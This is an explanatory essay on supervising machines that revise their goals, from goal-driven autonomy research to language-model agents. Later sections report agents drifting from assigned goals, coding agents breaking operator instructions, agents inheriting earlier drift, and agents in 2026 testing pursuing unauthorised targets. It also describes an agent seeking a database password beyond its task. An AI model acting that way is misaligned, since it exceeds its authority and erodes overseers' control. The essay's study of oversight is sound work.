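# Human supervision of machines that can revise their own goals

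## What it means for a machine to revise its goals

Most machines that act on their own take a goal from a person and keep it until the job ends. Some can revise their goals while they run, which means adding, dropping, replacing, postponing or reprioritizing them, usually in response to unexpected conditions. Driverless cars, drones, underwater vehicles and software agents all do this to some degree. The field that studies goal revision is called goal reasoning, which Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, describes as the study of agents that deliberate about their objectives and select them for themselves. Goal revision helps a machine cope with surprises, but it also leaves the person in charge less sure of what the machine will do next.

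A driverless car is taking a passenger to the airport when one of its sensors fails, so it gives up on reaching the airport and stops at the kerb. A drone searching a flooded district for survivors runs low on fuel, abandons the search and flies back to base to refuel. The car is an invented example, but the drone resembles vehicles in a disaster-relief system that Aha's research group designed and partly tested in simulation. Vehicles in that system return to a base station when they run short of fuel.

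### Actions, plans and goals

Much of what these machines do involves no change of goal. When the car brakes for a pedestrian, it changes only its action. When it meets a closed road and works out another route, it changes its plan, but it is still going to the airport. Its goal changes only when it gives up on the airport and heads for the kerb instead. Likewise, the drone changes its action when it steers against a gust, its plan when it searches the eastern streets before the western ones because of smoke, and its goal when it turns for base.

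In *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics*, Roberts, Vattam and colleagues define a goal as a state of the world to achieve or maintain, and a plan as a sequence of actions that turns the starting state into one that satisfies the goal. They write a state *s* as a set of facts and a goal *g* as a smaller set of facts, so the states that achieve the goal are all those that contain it: S_g = {s ∈ S | g ⊆ s}. The goal "passenger at the airport" is one fact and leaves open the route, the speed and the door where the car stops, so the plan can change completely while *g* stays the same.

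Their worked example is a vehicle that must travel from one point to another while a current pushes it sideways. It should stay within a preferred corridor if possible (a soft constraint) and must never leave an outer box (a hard constraint). When the current carries the vehicle out of the corridor, its software can respond without changing the destination. It can widen the range of drift it treats as normal, repair the plan, say by allowing more time, or plan again from scratch if an obstacle blocks the way. The software revises its goal if it puts the destination off until conditions improve, or abandons it and forms a new goal.

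Whether the drone's trip to base counts as a revision depends on why it returns and on how broadly people describe its job. If the operator scheduled a refuelling stop before launch, the stop is a step in the plan and the goal never changed. If the drone suspends the search because a headwind made it burn more fuel than expected, it has postponed one goal and taken up another, which is a revision even if the search resumes an hour later. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) separates an agent's mission, its overall purpose, from its goals, which can come and go while the mission stays the same. A colleague waiting for pictures of a particular street will see the detour as a change, even if someone who thinks only of the mission may not.

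Sifakis also sorts goals by how long they last. An invariant goal is one the machine must keep satisfying and never completes, such as avoiding collisions. A transient goal ends when the machine reaches it or gives it up, like parking or charging the battery to 80%. The car pursues both kinds at once, staying safe while it drives to the airport. When it stops at the kerb, it keeps its invariant goal and only replaces one transient goal with another, because the trip no longer fitted with staying safe. The kerb is a fallback goal, one that a machine adopts when it cannot safely continue. A machine may also change its transient goal to maintain itself. In Sifakis's design, a car whose battery drops below a threshold lists its options, such as two charging stations and its home base, and adopts the best one as its new transient goal without needing a person to direct it.

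A constraint is a condition that the machine must respect whatever its current goal, such as a no-fly zone. Constraints differ only slightly from lasting goals, and Sifakis describes invariant goals as constraints. One workable difference is that a constraint only rules actions out, whereas a lasting goal can require a new action, as when the goal of staying safe makes the car pull over to the kerb.

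### Supervision and its limits

The supervisor is the person who sets the machine's goals and limits, watches it work, and can correct or stop it. Supervision includes all of these activities, even those done before the machine moves. A product that its manufacturer calls autonomous still has supervision. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) cite with approval the view, from a US Defense Science Board report, that people supervise every machine to some degree. *Robots and humans as co-workers?* (2015) discusses a definition under which the software of an autonomous system embodies the limits its designers put on the decisions they delegate to it.

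A revision is authorised only if it stays within those limits. If the car's operator has allowed it to stop at the kerb after a sensor failure, the stop is authorised, even though nobody chose that kerb or that minute. If the drone leaves the flooded district to follow a plume of smoke, and nobody has allowed it to search elsewhere, the detour is unauthorised. Whether a revision is authorised is a separate question from whether it is wise, because the car's stop could strand a passenger on a dark road and the drone could find a survivor on its detour.

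The width of the limits depends on the machine's authority level, meaning how much it may do by itself. Levels range from acting only on command to acting without telling anyone, and most goal-reasoning agents are much closer to the first. According to Aha, they follow an operator's commands unless they are in a fully autonomous mode, for instance because the operator is out of reach, and even then they may consider only objectives that fit the operator's intent. He still calls goal reasoning inherently dangerous without proper constraints. One problem with the arrangement he describes is that the machine has the most freedom to change its goal when the supervisor is least able to see it do so.

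### Why revision makes a machine harder to predict

A supervisor who knows a machine's one fixed goal has to guess only how the machine will pursue it. If a car's goal is to reach the airport, the supervisor may not know whether it will take the motorway or the ring road, but knows where it will end up. If the car can change its goal, the supervisor must also know which conditions would make it switch and what its sensors and software currently register about the world.

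An experiment by Aha's group shows how much hangs on this. The researchers put goal-reasoning software aboard a small underwater vehicle and sent it to survey a region, then simulated a surface vessel that nobody had told it to expect. If the vehicle registered only engine noise, it went on surveying. If it registered sonar pings, the software inferred that the vessel was hostile and adopted the goal of reaching a safe point. Once the pings stopped, the vehicle went back to its survey. It responded as the researchers intended in all 25 simulated trials and in all six trials in the water. Now imagine a supervisor on shore who sees the vehicle's position and knows its orders, but has no access to its sonar. The same vessel passes on Monday and on Tuesday, and on Tuesday the vehicle leaves. It has done the right thing both times, and the supervisor could not have said on Tuesday morning which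 it would be. (On real missions, such vehicles may be out of contact for weeks.)

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) wrote in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that, ironically, "by making agents more adaptable, we might also make them less predictable." They argued from long study of teams and cockpits and ran no experiment to measure the effect. One reason to expect it, which psychology describes fairly exactly, is that a single observed action can fit several goals.

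Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. The animation paused at chosen points and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. As long as the dot was on a path that was about the shortest way to both A and B, viewers rated the two about equally. One step past the obstacle, towards A or towards B, and the uncertainty largely went. The researchers modelled these judgments with Bayes' rule:

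P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

In the model, a goal is more credible the better it explains the dot's movements and the more plausible it was to begin with. The study compared several versions of this model. In the simplest, the dot keeps one goal throughout, so a detour can only be noise. Another version, in which the goal may change after any step, explained the viewers' ratings best, with a 25% chance of change per step in the best fit. In one condition, for example, the dot went around a wall although a gap offered a shortcut to B, so viewers rated B as less likely. When the dot then turned towards B, they quickly switched to B. A change of goal explains both parts of the path.

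But an observer who allows for goal changes must give less weight to older evidence, which limits how confident they can become. Suppose a machine has two possible goals, A and B, and each step it makes is twice as likely under A as under B. If the goal is fixed, five such steps take an observer who began undecided to 97% confidence in A, and further steps push it towards certainty. If the goal may flip between A and B with a 5% chance before each step, confidence never climbs past about 95%, however long the observer watches. With a 25% chance, the ceiling is about 78%. The viewers in the experiment could also see the entire maze, all three goals and the dot's complete trail, but few supervisors have such a full view.

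The uncertainty also compounds over a run. Suppose there are ten decision points, and at each one, independently of the others, a 5% chance that the machine changes its goal without announcing it. The supervisor's forecast survives the whole run only if no change happens at any of the ten, and the chance of that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. So a machine that keeps its goal nineteen times out of twenty still upsets the forecast in two runs out of five. With twenty decision points the forecast survives 36% of the time. (Sifakis does the same kind of sum for database queries: at 90% reliability each, ten in a row all succeed only 35% of the time.)

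The 5% is made up, and treating the changes as independent is a simplification. Real changes probably bunch together, since a storm that forces one is likely to force another. At the same average rate, bunching leaves more runs with no changes and puts more changes in the rest. More important for supervision, the calculation counts only changes that surprise the supervisor. Someone who knows the triggers well enough to anticipate four changes out of five is surprised at only 1% of decision points, and her forecast holds about 90% of the time, even though the machine changes its goal as often as before.

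### The case for letting goals change

Fixed goals carry risks too. A car that keeps heading for the airport with a failed sensor and a drone that keeps searching until it crashes are both predictable in their aims, but neither is safe. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that software built around fixed tasks and goals can perform very well in the conditions its designers had in mind and fail badly when the context changes. Klein and colleagues, though worried about adaptable agents, hold that an agent that cannot readily represent or modify its goals will get in the way of the people it works with, because teams have to renegotiate their goals when the situation changes. *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* (2017) argues more narrowly that an agent that switches between goals will eventually escape dead ends in which an agent with a single goal gets stuck, but concedes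 that the switching agent is also prone to distraction and to giving up.

Some evidence comes from simulated air combat, where Aha's group tested software that controls uncrewed aircraft and can change their goals in mid-battle. The full version could detect several kinds of surprise, including low fuel, a flanking enemy and a failing plan. The group pitted it against weakened versions, including one that could detect only incoming missiles. The full version won significantly more often than every weakened version. It also changed its goals roughly five times as often as the version limited to missiles, which is a drawback for the supervisor. Some of the gain may come from better planning, since detecting a surprise can also lead to a new plan for the old goal, and the results may not carry over from the simulator to real combat.

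The supervisor mostly wants to predict the outcome, though, and a fixed goal is a poor guide to that once the world has changed. A drone that turns back at a known fuel level is easier to plan around than one that never turns back, since everyone knows roughly where it will be at nightfall. So the objection from predictability is strongest against changes whose triggers the supervisor does not know, and much weaker against a short, published list of fallback goals.

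### Foreseen goals and new ones

Cars and drones in service today are mostly on the easier side of that line. They switch among goals that their designers foresaw, such as stopping, landing or flying home. Even Aha's experimental underwater vehicle picked its goals by simple rules written by its programmers. In the extreme case, a designer would list the right goal for every situation the machine could meet, and goal reasoning would only require looking up the answer. Aha is interested in environments too complex for anyone to write such a list.

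*Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) proposes agents that generate and pursue their own goals, with human teaching influencing their choice rather than dictating it. Language-model agents, which use a large language model to choose and carry out a series of actions, can also generate goals, since they commonly break an assigned goal into subgoals that no designer listed. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) warns that an agent may come to mistake such an instrumental goal for its main one.

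That paper is about goal drift, in which an agent's behaviour departs from the goal in its instructions. The agents were tested in a stock-trading simulation, where they had to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund. Recent models held to the goal well, even under pressure to abandon it. But when given a record of earlier activity in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it.

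Drift is hard to describe as a machine choosing a new goal in response to a surprise. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways it happens. The intention may be missing from the text the model works from at later steps, or it may be there while the model loses track of which object it was about. The agent doesn't weigh one goal against another in either case. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that drift builds up gradually, through actions that each look plausible on their own. A supervisor can learn the fuel level at which a drone turns for home, but there may be no such threshold to learn for an agent that loses its goal in this way.

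## How a machine decides to change its goal

A supervisor has to know what triggers a change of goal in order to foresee one. In much of the research on goal reasoning, the trigger is an observation that the machine's plan did not predict. In a widely studied design called goal-driven autonomy, the machine responds to such an observation by forming a new goal through a fixed series of steps, which a person can follow on paper.

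### From a surprise to a new goal

An ordinary planner takes the current state and a goal and returns a series of actions. Under goal-driven autonomy, the planner also returns an expectation for each action, which describes how the world should look after the machine carries it out. Aha writes the plan as π = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ and the expectations as χ = ⟨χ₁, …, χₙ⟩. After action aᵢ, the software compares the sensor readings with χᵢ. If they match, the machine keeps its goal and goes on to the next action.

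Suppose a cargo ship is on its way to port, and its instruments show a rising swell where the plan assumed calm water. The software detects this mismatch, called a discrepancy, and generates an explanation, which is a hypothesis about the cause. Here the explanation is an approaching storm. The software then formulates a goal that would deal with the cause, which is to get the ship to shelter. It adds this goal to those already pending, deletes or alters any that no longer make sense, and chooses which one to hand to the planner. In this case it chooses shelter and keeps the cargo goal on the list, so the ship can go back to it when the storm has passed.

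Aha writes the whole cycle as β(s, g) → g′, a notation borrowed from Michael Cox, another goal-reasoning researcher. The function β takes the state *s* and the current goal *g* and returns a goal *g′*, which may be the same as *g*. A supervisor who knew β, *s* and *g* could predict every change. Usually she knows *g*, because she set it, but has only a rough idea of β and *s*.

The goal-reasoning software can respond only to the part of *s* that reaches it. When Aha's group tested goal-driven autonomy on an underwater vehicle, the low-level control software lost track of the vehicle's motion. The vehicle went well off course, but the control software never reported the deviation, so the goal-reasoning software had no discrepancy to work on. Somebody watching from a boat would easily have seen the deviation and wrongly expected the software to respond.

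The new goal depends on how the machine explains the surprise. If a car's brakes have no effect, the road may be icy or the brakes may have failed, and the two call for different goals. In a 2013 workshop volume that Aha co-edited, Bobrow, Brinn and colleagues describe a simulated driver that begins a turn on a patch of ice, for which it has no rule. With the surprise-handling software switched off, the driver responds to the loss of grip by turning the wheel further, as it would for any drift off course, and crashes into a building on the corner. With the software switched on, it suspends the goal of following its route and adopts the goals of regaining control and avoiding a crash. It steers in the direction of travel, brakes, misses the turn and stops safely beyond the ice. It then resumes the suspended goal and plans a new route to its destination.

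In the second half of this small demonstration, the software compared the skid with ordinary driving, identified ice as the new element, and added it to its list of hazards. It then drove around the next patch. The same road condition had first caused a change of goal and then only a change of plan, so a supervisor who used the first response to predict the second would have been wrong.

### What happens to the old goal

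Aha lists among the limitations of goal-driven autonomy that it covers little about goals the machine sets aside and has no explicit way to represent the constraints on a goal. His group's later model, the goal lifecycle, records the stage each goal has reached. The software formulates a goal, selects it for pursuit, expands it into one or more possible plans, commits to one of them and dispatches it for execution. If the results differ from what the plan predicted, the software evaluates the goal. It then has much the same options as the vehicle pushed off course by a current, from repairing the plan to deferring or dropping the goal.

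Aha's group tried the lifecycle in a simulated disaster, where two vehicles had to search an airport and two office buildings for a local official. For each search goal, the software set a limit on how much of the search pattern could remain unflown by a given time. It chose the airport first and predicted the best and worst progress to expect there. When progress reached the worst case, the software evaluated the goal and, if the goal was neither complete nor failed, tried to repair or replace the plan. The group found that the options for repairing and revising goals let the system complete more of them under changing conditions. The setup also suits a supervisor fairly well, since she can watch the single number that triggers the evaluation.

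The lifecycle also shows why a supervisor should ask about a machine's deferred goals as well as its current one, since the machine can return to them. If a drone has put off searching the eastern streets and the supervisor thinks it has abandoned that search, she may send a rescue helicopter into the same airspace an hour before the drone comes back.

### What ARTUE gained over replanning

A machine can respond to surprises more simply by making a new plan for its old goal, and then the supervisor always knows the goal. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, tested whether goal reasoning does better than this kind of replanning. Their agent, ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), commanded vessels in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator for training US Navy officers in anti-submarine warfare.

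*Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* (McKenney and Ruml, 2023) summarises ARTUE's three scenarios. In one, ARTUE is identifying nearby ships when a submarine attacks without warning, which adds the goals of finding and destroying the submarine. In another, it is carrying cargo when lightning strikes an iceberg and a severe storm begins, so it must seek shelter and also rescue people from a sinking ship. In the last, it hunts a submarine that is laying mines, and the mines also need sweeping. Molineaux and colleagues reported that ARTUE performed well and that each of its components, including goal management, contributed.

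Three years later the same researchers published a broader comparison, which *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning* (Paredes and Ruml, 2017) describes. It used the Navy simulator and a strategy game called Battle of Survival to compare goal reasoning with two alternatives. One made a single plan at the start, and the other replanned whenever necessary, but always towards the initial goal. Goal reasoning outperformed both. In one game scenario, some destinations turn out to be unreachable, which replanning can't fix. In another, an enemy stays hidden until it attacks a harvesting vehicle, and by then it is too late to send a defender. A replanner whose only goal is to bring the harvester home has no reason to deploy the defender earlier.

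A related agent, described in *Applying Goal-Driven Autonomy to StarCraft* (Weber, Mateas and Jhala, 2010), won 73% of its games against the strategy game's built-in opponent and outranked 48% of the human players on a competitive server. These results were respectable for 2010, but the win rate alone does not show how much of the success came from reasoning about goals.

ARTUE's gain also depended on much human preparation. Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011), in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, explain that experts wrote rules for which goal to adopt in which situation, and gave each goal a fixed level of intensity to rank it against the others. One such rule would be to adopt the goal of having the ship in shelter if there are signs of a storm. This is close to ideal for a supervisor, who can read the rules and intensities and work out in advance what the ship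 will do. But ARTUE could not respond sensibly to situations that its experts had left out.

Powell and colleagues therefore built a version that learned its rules by questioning an expert, played by another program, and taking criticism afterwards. Over 30 training trials, it reached about 90% of the original ARTUE's performance and stayed there, after five trials in the submarine hunt and fifteen in the iceberg scenario. It asked an average of 26.9 questions per training run in the submarine hunt and 11.2 in the iceberg scenario. Without criticism it could fail catastrophically, because its questions alone never exposed an early mistaken assumption.

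The learning agent is harder to understand than the original. It described each situation with 40 to 70 facts and had to learn which ones mattered for the choice of goal, usually only one to five. In one example the researchers give, the agent correctly seeks shelter, but partly because a helicopter is at a certain position. A supervisor who saw only the decision would approve of it. She would discover the flaw only when the agent failed to seek shelter from a storm because the helicopter was somewhere else.

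### Weighing motives

Aha's group tried another way around the hand-written rules. A successor called M-ARTUE (the M stands for "motivated") has no rule that links a storm to shelter. It scores every candidate goal against a few standing motives and pursues the one with the highest total:

score(g) = Σₘ uₘ(s) × fₘ(X_g)

Here uₘ(s) is the urgency of motive *m* in the current state *s*. X_g is the sequence of states the machine predicts it will pass through if it pursues goal *g*, and fₘ(X_g) is the fitness of that sequence, or how well it would serve the motive. M-ARTUE has three motives. The social motive favours goals that came from the operator, and its urgency rises the longer the machine goes without achieving any of them. The opportunity motive favours saving resources and keeping options open, and grows more urgent as supplies run down. The exploration motive favours places the machine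 has not yet visited, and its urgency starts high and fades. M-ARTUE was tested in a simulated Mars landscape with hazards, where the task was to move up to three rovers to their destinations within a fixed number of actions. It performed about as well as ARTUE at all three levels of difficulty, without anyone having to write rules for choosing goals in that landscape.

An invented drone with two motives shows what this does to a supervisor's forecast. The drone can survey a district, as its operator asked, or fly off to refuel. Serving the operator has urgency 0.5. Conserving resources has urgency *u*, which climbs as the tank empties. Surveying has a fitness of 1 for serving the operator and 0.2 for conserving resources, and refuelling has 0 and 0.9. The scores are then

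survey: 0.5 × 1 + u × 0.2 = 0.5 + 0.2u

refuel: 0.5 × 0 + u × 0.9 = 0.9u

| Urgency of conserving (u) | Survey | Refuel | Goal pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.27 | survey |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.54 | survey |
| 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.63 | survey |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.675 | refuel |
| 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.81 | refuel |

The drone switches to refuelling once 0.9*u* exceeds 0.5 + 0.2*u*, which happens when *u* passes 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. A rise in *u*, a number inside the drone, from 0.71 to 0.72 is therefore enough to make it leave the district, without a command or any unusual event outside.

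If *u* is the fraction of fuel already used, the drone switches goals with about 29% of its fuel left, and the supervisor might note that it "goes home at 29%". That is right only while the other numbers stay the same. Suppose the drone follows M-ARTUE's social motive and hours pass without a survivor being found, so that the urgency of serving the operator rises to 0.6. The threshold is that urgency divided by 0.7, so it rises to 0.86 and the drone stays until 14% of its fuel is left. At an urgency of 0.7 or more it never turns back, because *u* cannot go above 1. The less success the drone has, the longer it keeps flying, which is probably the opposite of what anyone wanted. A fixed fuel reserve, imposed as a constraint, would prevent the worst cases.

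Weather also moves the threshold, because fitness depends on the states the drone expects to pass through. If a headwind makes surveying use more fuel and lowers its fitness for conserving resources from 0.2 to 0.1, the switch comes at *u* = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, with more than a third of the fuel left. The calculation also assumes that the supervisor knows all the candidate goals. If the drone could also land on a roof, with fitness 0 and 1, that goal would outscore refuelling at every value of *u* above zero, and the drone would land there and never return to the base, where the supervisor expects it.

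So to foresee the change, she needs to know the candidate goals, the motives, the formula for each urgency, the drone's current fuel and record of success, and its forecast of the resources each goal would require. That is a lot to track for a person who may be watching other things, but the machine has all this information and could show her how close the two scores are.

In some designs, the machine's motives also change. Addison (2026), in *La VIDA*, describes an agent for long deployments whose motivation system adjusts gradually as it gains experience pursuing goals. Her tests suggest that it pursues more useful goals than the same agent without motivations. Such an agent may well suit its surroundings better after six months than on its first day, but a supervisor who worked out its thresholds at the start would have to work them out again.

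### How often to reconsider

Another problem is that the drone may keep changing direction after it turns for base. Suppose it turned at *u* = 0.72, with the urgency of serving the operator at 0.5. A few minutes later it has burned more fuel, so *u* is 0.74, but it has also gone longer without achieving anything for the operator, so that urgency has risen to 0.55. Surveying now scores 0.698 and refuelling 0.666. If the drone recalculates now, it will go back to the survey, and some minutes later it may turn round again, so a drone that follows the rule can burn its fuel going back and forth.

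The obvious solution is for the machine to keep a goal for a while after choosing it. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff tested how long that commitment should last. They used a simplified form of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear at random. An agent scores points by reaching a hole before it disappears. Planning a path takes time, and the holes keep changing while the agent plans.

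The experimenters varied how many steps of its plan an agent carried out before it reconsidered. A bold agent finished the entire plan first, a cautious agent reconsidered after every step, and others fell in between. The experimenters also varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed, and how long planning took. They measured effectiveness as the points an agent scored divided by the points it could have scored.

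In a slowly changing world the bold agents did better, because the cautious ones spent their time re-examining plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly the cautious agents did better, because they noticed when a hole had disappeared and could take advantage of a new one nearby, while a bold agent would follow its path to the end. Bold agents had the advantage when planning took longer. Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that kept to their plans but reconsidered when something relevant happened, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for, and these outperformed agents that were blindly committed.

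A rough calculation shows where the trade-off comes from. Suppose each reconsideration costs a machine two seconds, and on average something makes its current goal obsolete once every 100 seconds. If it reconsiders every *T* seconds, it loses a fraction 2/T of its time to reconsidering. It also spends about T/200 of its time on an obsolete goal, because it takes half an interval, on average, to notice. The sum of the two is smallest at T = 20 seconds. If the world changes a hundred times more slowly, the best interval is 200 seconds, only ten times as long. (The model leaves out the cost of switching itself, which would argue for still longer intervals.)

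Tileworld is a toy environment, and its agents had no supervisor. When a person supervises a real machine, the reconsideration interval also determines how long she can be sure of its goal. If the drone reconsiders every 200 seconds and has just chosen to survey, she can look away for three minutes. If it reconsiders at every step, she cannot rely on its goal beyond the next step. Boldness therefore helps the supervisor, and in a slowly changing world it does little harm to the machine's performance. In a fast-changing world it does more harm, so reconsidering only on specified events is an attractive compromise, provided she knows what those events are. Goal-driven autonomy is a version of this compromise in which the events are discrepancies.

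### Machines with no list of goals

A machine need not store its goals as separate items, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. Paredes and Ruml doubt that goal reasoning has to be a separate process. They hypothesize that the right kind of planner might do just as well on its own. ARTUE performed worse with its goal-reasoning part removed, but McKenney and Ruml point out that this proves little, just as an engine that fails without its carburettor does not show that every engine needs one.

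To support this, they built a simulated navy ship whose only aim is to keep its penalty points low. Each move adds 1 point, a hit on a cargo ship adds 20, the loss of a cargo ship adds 80, and the navy ship's own destruction adds 40. Hidden submarines hunt the cargo ships, and the navy ship can detect them only from an adjacent square. Before each move, the planner generates 30 versions of the world that fit its observations so far, with the submarines in different places. For every possible move, it finds the continuation with the lowest penalty in each version, looking five steps ahead, and it makes the move with the lowest average. Across 200 random worlds, this planner did better than a fixed patrol and better than a ship that patrolled and went to the aid of cargo ships under attack, but worse than a planner that could see all the submarines.

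The ship patrolled, although nobody had given it the goal of patrolling. In one example it sat still, because its model of the world contained no submarines and moving carried a one-point penalty. Then submarines attacked two cargo ships at once, and it had to revise both its model and its behaviour. The software's objective stayed the same throughout, although anyone watching would say that the ship had changed its goal from waiting to defending. McKenney and Ruml did not run ARTUE in these worlds, so the experiment shows that a machine can do without explicit goal reasoning in a setting of this kind, but leaves open which approach is better. A drawback of the planner is that a supervisor has no list of goals to consult, though she could work out from its short table of penalties that the ship will risk itself to save a cargo ship.

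A language-model agent works from a text that begins with its instructions and grows as the agent adds its actions and their results. At each step, the model produces the next action from the whole text. The assigned goal is a sentence or two near the top. The agent may keep a written list of tasks, but this is also text, and nothing forces the model to follow it. The agent has no stored expectation or score threshold that triggers a change of goal.

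*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents keep their goals under these conditions. The researchers put agents in charge of a simulated stock portfolio, gave them a goal in their standing instructions, and exposed them to competing objectives while they traded. In some runs, an agent had to work towards a temporary goal before returning to its original one. The researchers counted drift through both action, such as buying stock that served the wrong goal, and inaction, such as failing to sell stock bought for the earlier goal. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic.

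All four drifted to some degree. The best performer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional prompting, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting (a token is a word or part of a word, so this is roughly the length of a novel). Drift correlated with the agents' growing tendency, as the text got longer, to continue the pattern of their earlier actions. This fits how the agents work, since after 100,000 tokens, 500 tokens of instructions make up half a per cent of what the model is reading, and most of the rest is a record of what the agent did before. Drift through inaction must be especially hard for a supervisor to catch, because the supervisor would have to notice that the agent had not made a sale.

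These models are now several generations old. *Inherited Goal Drift* found newer models steadier in the same trading simulation but prone to continue a weaker agent's drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted the inherited drift consistently. A model's general tendency to put its standing instructions above later ones was a poor guide to whether it would resist. The paper also reports preliminary signs of the same effect in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to decide which patients to treat first. When one agent takes over a half-finished job from another, a supervisor may therefore learn more from checking who wrote the record the new agent is working from than from knowing how well the model usually follows its standing instructions.

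In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied programming rather than trading. Their agents, running on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, did realistic coding tasks under an instruction that favoured one side of a trade-off, such as convenience over security. The agents broke the instruction more often when it went against values that the models seem to hold strongly, such as security and privacy, than when it agreed with them. Pressure from the surroundings and a longer accumulated record made violations more likely. This asymmetry makes drift a little more predictable. An operator who orders an agent to weaken security can expect it to stop following that order sooner than an order to be careful.

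In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their agents went after unauthorised targets during testing. The drift experiments are of little help in estimating how often to expect this. They measure how well an agent keeps its assigned goal when a known rival goal competes with it, but in a real deployment nobody has specified the rival goal beforehand.

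## Which goals a machine may change without permission

Before a machine starts work, its supervisor has to decide which of its goals it may change without asking her. If she permits very few changes, it will keep interrupting her or sit idle until she answers, but if she permits many, it may drop the one goal she cared about. She can start by sorting its goals by where they come from.

### One operator and a team of drones

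Suppose one operator directs a team of drones searching a road for a missing lorry. The team's goals fall into three classes. User-specified goals come from the operator, in this case finding the lorry. Delegated goals are ones the software manages within the authority she has given it, which could include taking a closer look at anything that resembles the lorry. Internal goals support the system's own operation, such as keeping two drones within radio range of each other.

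She could borrow the authority levels from a pilots' scale, PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks). RoboticLab's *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy* describes the scale as running from level 0, where the pilot has full authority, to level 5, where the system does. At level 1 the computer gives advice only on request, and at level 2 it gives advice without being asked. At level 3 it may also act, once the pilot has authorised the action. At level 4 it acts unless the pilot revokes the action.

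Levels 3 and 4 differ in what happens when the operator doesn't reply. Suppose a drone's software proposes leaving the road to inspect a lorry in a side street, and the operator is busy for two minutes. At level 3 the drone stays where it is, and the lorry may be gone by the time she looks up. At level 4 the drone leaves without her reply, and nobody is watching its stretch of road. An operator could set different levels for different goals, such as level 3 for user-specified goals and level 4 or 5 for most delegated goals.

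A request for permission can also go wrong when the operator does reply, because a yes or a no conveys little. An operator who rejects a goal may mean that it is a bad idea, that it is a bad idea for now, or that she hasn't had time to look at it. If she means "not yet" and the software treats the goal as ruled out, the software may never propose it again.

Small fixes create new problems. If the software repeats its request every minute, it will keep distracting her from the rest of the search. If it goes ahead without waiting for her answer, it will be acting without authority.

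The operator and the software could also hold goals jointly. Each could share evidence for or against a goal, and the operator could leave the goal open if she is unsure.

Suppose a drone over a flooded district detects a warm spot on a roof. The odds that someone was there had been 1 to 9. The warm spot is three times as likely if there is a person, which raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. The operator has heard that rescuers cleared the street yesterday, and she thinks such a report is only a third as likely if someone is still there, so the odds return to 1 to 9. An hour later, another drone picks up shouting, which is 18 times as likely if there is a person on the roof. The odds are now 18 to 9, or 67%. If the team's rule is to inspect any roof above 50%, a drone inspects this one. If the software had instead asked for a yes or no at first, an unsure operator might have rejected the inspection,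 and software that treated her answer as final would not have proposed it again when the shouting began.

The drawback is that the operator no longer has a firm way to say no. If she wants the drones to stay away from the roof because a helicopter is about to land there, she needs to enter that as a constraint so that evidence of survivors cannot outweigh it. The system may also count the same evidence twice, for instance when two drones report a warm spot from the same faulty heat map.

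### The same classes in a driverless car

The three classes carry over to other machines fairly easily. For the car on its way to the airport, they might look like this:

| Class | Example | Who may change it | Who should hear of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-specified | Bring the passenger to the airport | The passenger, though the car may suspend the trip to stop safely | Passenger and supervisor, at once and with the reason |
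| Delegated | Recharge between trips | The car, using chargers the operating company has approved | The supervisor, on her screen or in a log |
| Internal | Keep an accurate estimate of its own position | The car | Nobody, unless it affects the trip |

The exception in the top row is the fallback goal of stopping at the kerb. The company has to approve this goal in advance because there is no time to ask for permission when a sensor fails. It should choose fallback goals carefully, since some have caused harm.

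A goal can move from one class to another as circumstances change. Recharging is a delegated goal when the car has no passengers. But if a passenger has a flight to catch, a half-hour stop to charge changes the passenger's own goal, and the car should ask. The car can also have more than one user. The operating company may want it at the station by six while the passenger wants to stop at a shop on the way, so somebody has to decide in advance whose goal has priority.

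It is mostly safe to let a car change its internal goals without permission. A language-model agent's internal goals deserve more suspicion because the agent makes up many of them itself. An agent told to repair a program may conclude that it needs the password to a customer database. Getting the password is a step towards the user's goal, but it could do far more damage than openly refusing to repair the program. So a supervisor should also sort goals by what the machine might do to other people while pursuing them, whoever set the goals.

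### Limits that hold whatever the goal

A supervisor who cannot foresee every goal can still impose constraints that apply to all of them. Geographic bounds are the most familiar kind. A drone that may not leave the flooded district must obey that limit whether it is searching, returning to base, or pursuing a goal that nobody expected.

Even this simple limit takes some care, because a drone cannot stop on a line. Suppose it flies at speed *v*, takes a time *t* to react, brakes at a rate *a*, and may be wrong about its position by a distance *e*. It must begin to stop at least this far inside the boundary:

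d = v × t + v² / (2a) + e

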